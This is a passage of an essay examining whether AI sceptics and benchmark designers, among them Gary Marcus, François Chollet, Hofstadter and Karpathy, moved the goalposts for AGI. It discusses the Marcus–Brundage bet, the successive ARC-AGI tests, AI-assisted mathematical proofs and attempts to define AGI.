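| Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours | No | Yes | Arguable |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | No | Yes | Arguable |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | No | Yes | Arguable |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction | No | Yes | Not met |
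| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | No | Yes | Not met |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human involvement | No | Yes | Disputed |

The last column is a rough reading of the evidence, because the judges have not ruled yet. Marcus reads the evidence far more strictly, and wrote in September 2026 that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero".

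He can defend that figure by pointing to the words "reliably", "bug-free" and "without hallucinating", because AI still makes things up and one invented case spoils a legal brief. Most human programmers would also fail under such a strict reading, since hardly anyone writes 10,000 lines without a bug. The terms of the bet are more generous than that reading. Marcus and Brundage told the judges to ask whether each task is feasible at modest cost, for example with a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of a person's work. With those resources, an AI could check every case it cited many times over. The judges should also not count a task as failed merely because no company has tried it, a problem that has affected the Atari condition in Metaculus's weak AGI question.

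The evidence is strongest for the proofs. In November an AI working with a mathematician produced a 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Translating an ordinary paper into Lean should usually be easier, but the bet requires success on all 20 papers, which come from different areas.

Even on a generous reading of the terms, Brundage would struggle to win. If AI still can't write prize-worthy books and screenplays, the judges have to accept all eight of the other tasks, including the scientific discoveries. He also gave Marcus ten-to-one odds, which are fair only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. In January 2025 the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

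Forecasters on a separate Metaculus question thought it 96% likely that AI would do more than two of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030. Metaculus users therefore expected Marcus to lose by his older test and win by his newer one, which raises the question of whether he moved the goalposts between the two.

He had made the test harder. Four of the five tasks from 2022 are also on the 2024 list. An AI that could do only those four would have passed the first test, which required three, but would be only halfway to the eight required by the second. One reader of the bet remarked that few people can write Pulitzer-caliber books or make Nobel-caliber discoveries, so these tasks require more than AGI. The two lists had somewhat different purposes, though. The later one drew partly on an essay about matching leading humans, and both men agreed only that eight successes would be "strong evidence"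 of generality.

Marcus did this openly, three years before the deadline, with an opponent who accepted the terms. Some of the tasks had already appeared in a 2024 piece listing things ordinary people do that he seriously doubted AI would do by the end of 2025, including driving in an unfamiliar place without human help and mastering a new video game.

The test also changed in smaller ways. In June 2024 he made it harder by adding a note to the 2022 offer saying that a single system had to do all three tasks, but he dated the note, and the requirement follows from the word "general". The bet with Brundage relaxed this requirement by allowing some tailoring to each task. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, the two men also made the proofs task easier by limiting it to papers that build on mathematics already in formal libraries, where it had previously covered "arbitrary"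 proofs.

Marcus fixed his tests beforehand, and most of his changes are fair, but he should be willing to honor the first list as well as the second. The kitchen task is the only one of the five that AI clearly can't do. Marcus quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks as saying that no humanoid robot now in use is close to even 1% as productive as a person. But the 2022 rule requires only three of the five tasks, and AI may need to pass just one more, either the film or the large program.

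### "Pure fantasy"

Marcus's lists are more careful than some of his remarks. For example, he called a July 2025 forecast about AI in mathematics by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, "pure fantasy". Todd counts it among the few forecasts that matched what happened.

A year later AI settled the Jacobian conjecture. Others had verified the result by the next morning, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026). In September OpenAI released its solution to the Millennium Prize problem about fluids, and on October 6 it released 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was the most famous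 open problem in mathematics. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

The day after OpenAI's release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the new system could be either a legitimate step toward AGI or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data with "no generality whatsoever". He complained that OpenAI had said nothing about its method or its failure rate, so nobody could tell which. This is the defence from chess again, and he put it well because he named the narrow route he suspected. But he didn't mention the forecast he had called a fantasy fifteen months earlier.

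Marcus attached no probability to that word, but he can hardly have meant more than a few percent. If he would have given Schmidt's forecast 5% and somebody else gave it 50%, the outcome favors the other person by a factor of ten. An honest account would begin with that and then ask what the mathematics implies about AGI, since Marcus could have been wrong about the mathematics and still right about AGI.

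His response to the Riemann proof was warmer. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that it didn't mean AGI had arrived, because Alpöge had guided the AI for months and wouldn't have had to if AGI existed. Marcus added that the proof, at 250,000 pages, was hardly elegant and that nobody had yet drawn general lessons from it.

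The point about guidance goes back to the bet with Brundage, which two years earlier had required discoveries "with little or no human involvement". By those terms, this proof probably doesn't count. The point is weaker as an argument about AGI, because a doctoral student also needs months of guidance from a brilliant supervisor, and nobody doubts that the student has general intelligence. The complaint about elegance is new. The bet didn't require a proof to be short, although "paradigm-shifting" does suggest that other people should learn something from it.

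The Riemann proof is unusually good evidence because so many people had named the problem beforehand, as Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argued that after the earlier results, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but nobody could say that about the problem most often named in advance as a warning sign. He added that forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035 a week before the announcement.

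That supports Yudkowsky's claim that AI will become very good at anything with a definite test. It provides little evidence about tasks without one, such as running a company or writing a novel, and Marcus's remaining doubts are mostly about those tasks.

### ARC-AGI and its successors

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, has replaced his test twice. He published the first version in November 2019 with a paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which argues that skill at a task says little about intelligence because a developer can produce skill with enough training data. The paper defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Each of Chollet's puzzles shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing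 old puzzles should help little.

Chollet said in 2019 that a program that matched people on the test would show that one could teach an AI a wide range of tasks that normally require humanlike intelligence, using only a handful of demonstrations. He also listed the test's weaknesses, including that he hadn't established its validity.

For five years progress was slow. The best program in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. In June 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, which required a score of 85% for its grand prize, and the best eligible entry that year reached 53.5%. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. In one study, ordinary people averaged about 64% on a public set of the puzzles.

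Chollet immediately called o3 a surprising and important leap and wrote that people would have to update their intuitions about what AI could do. But he added that passing the test didn't amount to AGI and that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. He said AGI would be here when it became impossible to devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

His next test was already in development when o3 passed the first. The ARC Prize team had been working on ARC-AGI-2 since 2022 and described it in a report published about two weeks before the o3 result. The report also gave a reason to replace the first version. Together, the entries in the 2020 contest had solved 49% of its hidden puzzles, which meant that crude search, a narrow method, could solve about half of them.

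| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | November 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| What it tests | Finding the rule behind a grid puzzle | The same, with rules that interact or depend on context | Learning an unfamiliar game with no stated rules or goal |
| People | About 64% on average | About 60% on average; at least two people solved every puzzle | People can finish every game |
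| AI at or soon after release | 20% (2020) | Below 5% | Below 1% |
| Later AI scores | 87.5% (December 2024) | 24% in the 2025 contest, 91% in the 2026 contest | 63% (September 2026), 100% with a special setup (December 2026) |
| When the team announced a successor | Two weeks before o3's score | July 2025, with the best AI at about 16% | |

Programs have now beaten ARC-AGI-2 too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the contest whose results came out on December 4, 2026. The winning score was 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier, and every winning program can run offline. Large commercial models had come close much earlier. A version of Google's Gemini scored almost 85% in February, a month before ARC-AGI-3 came out.

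The third version of ARC-AGI changed the kind of ability being tested as well as the difficulty. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions as measuring "passive fluid intelligence", while ARC-AGI-3 requires an agent to adapt as it goes along. The agent has to explore a small game, work out its goal and reach it without wasting moves. Chollet's team had previewed games of this kind in July 2025, long before AI was good at the older puzzles, so it didn't invent them to undercut AI's success on those puzzles.

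This time an AI company disputed the test. In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding problem in graph theory and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, did so badly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official test program had not let the model keep its earlier reasoning or compress a long history to make room for more. With both settings on, the score tripled, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

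OpenAI raised this objection after seeing a low score, which is when people are most likely to find fault with a test. But the objection is specific, and anyone with access to the model can check it. A person who forgot her own reasoning after every move would also play badly. The fix is awkward, though, because it came from the company being scored, and the test partly measures whether an AI can manage unfamiliar situations without help from its makers.

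By September the organizers' standard setup let a model carry forward notes it chose to keep. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with this setup, using $26,000 of computing. In December GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, but only with an adapter suited to its provider, as Faisal notes. Anyone quoting a score should therefore say which setup produced it.

Chollet shortened his AGI timeline, as o3 should have led him to do. In 2025 he said it had fallen from about ten years to about five because models had begun to adapt to problems they hadn't seen before. His explanation of o3 is more doubtful. He had long argued that language models alone would not solve his puzzles, and he suggested that o3 was something more, a system that searches through possible chains of reasoning. OpenAI researchers described this family of models as language models with more reinforcement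 learning. If they are right, he was wrong about what language models could become, and his account of o3 makes that error look smaller.

The name ARC-AGI has also remained a problem for Chollet. It suggests that passing the test means AGI, so each new version looks like a retreat. The series does follow a consistent rule, since he will stop making new versions when he can't find tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. But the rule sets no deadline for that search and doesn't say who decides when it is over. AI scores on the first two versions rose from low to near the top, much faster on the second than on the first. If the third has been beaten within nine months of its release, the decreasing time it takes AI to beat each version is better evidence about AGI than any single score.

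### Hofstadter and Karpathy change their minds

Hofstadter's second reversal was larger than the one over chess. In June 2022 he wrote in The Economist that GPT-3 was clueless about its own cluelessness. He and a colleague had asked it nonsense questions, such as when Egypt was carried across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and it had answered with a date. About a year later, he said in a podcast interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had thought that machines that could rival human minds were too far off to worry about. Now he felt that AI would soon eclipse humanity, though he didn't know whether that would take five years or twenty.

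He named the results that had gradually undermined his old view, from chess and Go to language models, and said that the pace had caught him completely off guard. He didn't propose a new test or claim that he had meant something else. The concession was very candid, but it was a weak forecast because he offered only a feeling and a wide range. Although he conceded that AI was powerful, he still found its prose hollow, and that summer he published a scathing account in The Atlantic of a text that GPT-4 had written in his voice.

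Andrej Karpathy reversed his view within two months. In October 2025 he expected AI agents to need another decade, but in December he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" and compared the change in his profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake.

Wiblin asks what anyone could have learned so quickly. The prevailing view that autumn, which Karpathy had helped to spread, was that agents needed a major advance first, such as the ability to keep learning on the job. As far as Wiblin can tell, nobody made progress on that or any other supposed obstacle. Instead, models became less likely to make a mistake at each step, until handing over a whole task was quicker than doing it oneself. Someone who had said that agents would fail without continual learning should therefore lower their confidence in that claim and in any AGI date that rests on it.

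The reversal was narrower than it sounds, though. Karpathy was writing about programming, the task at which AI is strongest, and his post gave no new date for AGI. He could be amazed by coding agents and still, without contradiction, expect to wait years for an AI that can do the rest of an office worker's job. We would need an updated version of his ten-year estimate to know how far he had moved.

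Daniel Litt, whose concerns had led Marcus and Brundage to soften the proofs task in their bet, made the clearest concession. In March 2025 he used social media to challenge predictions about AI that he considered overblown, which led to a bet on whether AI could write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that he had conceded by August 2026, with more than three years of the bet left to run. He could have waited for the deadline or argued about what makes a journal prestigious, but the written bet made both harder. It also left him free to keep any doubts he had about AI outside mathematics.

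### Attempts to fix the target

In October 2025, 33 researchers, including Dan Hendrycks and Dawn Song, tried to settle what the test for AGI should be. Their paper, *A Definition of AGI*, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Marcus and Schmidt both co-authored the paper, within months of their disagreement over mathematics.

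The paper bases its measure on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human mental abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results. The measure divides intelligence into ten areas worth 10% each, so an AI that matched a well-educated adult in all of them would score 100%.

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
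| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The table gives reason not to extend the line from 27% to 57% and conclude that AGI will arrive around early 2029. Almost all of the gain came in areas where AI was already improving, while the score for storing long-term memories stayed at zero. If it stays there, progress elsewhere can't lift the total above 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that developers can disguise this gap by feeding a model enormous amounts of text each time it runs, but this takes a lot of computation and doesn't replace learning from experience.

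The scale also has a ceiling. The paper tests the mathematics a well-educated adult knows, up to calculus, so GPT-5 already had full marks, and proving the Riemann hypothesis would not raise a system's score. That is reasonable in a definition of AGI, since hardly any human could prove it either. But people who took the mathematical results of 2026 as a sign of AGI and people who dismissed them can both cite the paper. Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice, and an employer might think that an assistant who remembers nothing from one day to the next has lost far more than a tenth of her usefulness.

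Other people think AGI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed in 2023 that the leading language models were an early and flawed form of it. In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued in Nature that human-level AI exists by reasonable standards, including Alan Turing's. In a 2025 experiment, judges who chatted with GPT-4.5 and a person took the AI for the human 73% of the time. Chen and his colleagues argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every field, because no human has either, and that it doesn't require a humanlike way of thinking or a body. In their view, people deny that AGI has arrived because they demand things of AI that they would never demand of a person.

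They are right about many critics. A test that most adults would fail can't be a test of whether AI has reached the human level, and the Pulitzer and Oscar tasks have this fault if read as minimum requirements. The reference to Turing is weaker. His test was also a stand-in, and a chatbot that can sustain a short conversation may have passed it with a narrow ability, as Deep Blue did with chess.

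The best reply is that AI still can't do some ordinary things. It struggles to learn a job over months, and in mid-2026 it still failed at nearly all month-long office projects. A defender can answer, correctly, that a person with severe amnesia is still intelligent. But she couldn't do most jobs, and an AI with the same limitation wouldn't fulfil a forecast of AI that can do nearly all cognitive work. The two sides largely agree about what AI can do, but disagree about whether "AGI" means a kind of mind or a capacity to do the work. No experiment will settle that dispute, but a forecast can still be judged by the definition the forecaster used at the time.

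### Before or after the result

The dates sort most of these changes fairly well.

| Change of test | What had happened by then | Before or after the result |
|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter drops chess as a sign of general intelligence (1996) | Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in a game | After |
| Marcus requires a single system (June 2024) | Musk had never taken up the bet, and its deadline was years away | Before |
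| Marcus goes from three tasks of five to eight of ten (December 2024) | The same | Before |
| ARC Prize announces ARC-AGI-2 (December 2024) | Best contest entry at 53.5% | Before, by two weeks |
| Chollet says AGI is here when no task is easy for people and hard for AI (December 2024) | o3 had just passed | Published with the result |
| ARC Prize previews ARC-AGI-3 (July 2025) | AI at about 16% on ARC-AGI-2 | Before |
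| OpenAI asks for two settings on ARC-AGI-3 (July 2026) | Its model had scored badly | After |
| Marcus faults the Riemann proof for its length (November 2026) | The proof was out | After |

Changing a test after the result is known can be justified. Hofstadter's change was correct, and OpenAI's may be. Such a change needs a reason that would have seemed good to someone who didn't know the result. "The machine can't do anything else" meets that standard, but "the proof is too long" doesn't. Even a change made in advance can be evasive, because a sceptic who makes the test harder early enough will never have to admit that AI passed the old one. Marcus could soon be in that position. If one system can follow a film, discuss a novel and translate proofs before 2030, AGI will have arrived by the rule he offered Musk, even if he has already won his bet with Brundage.
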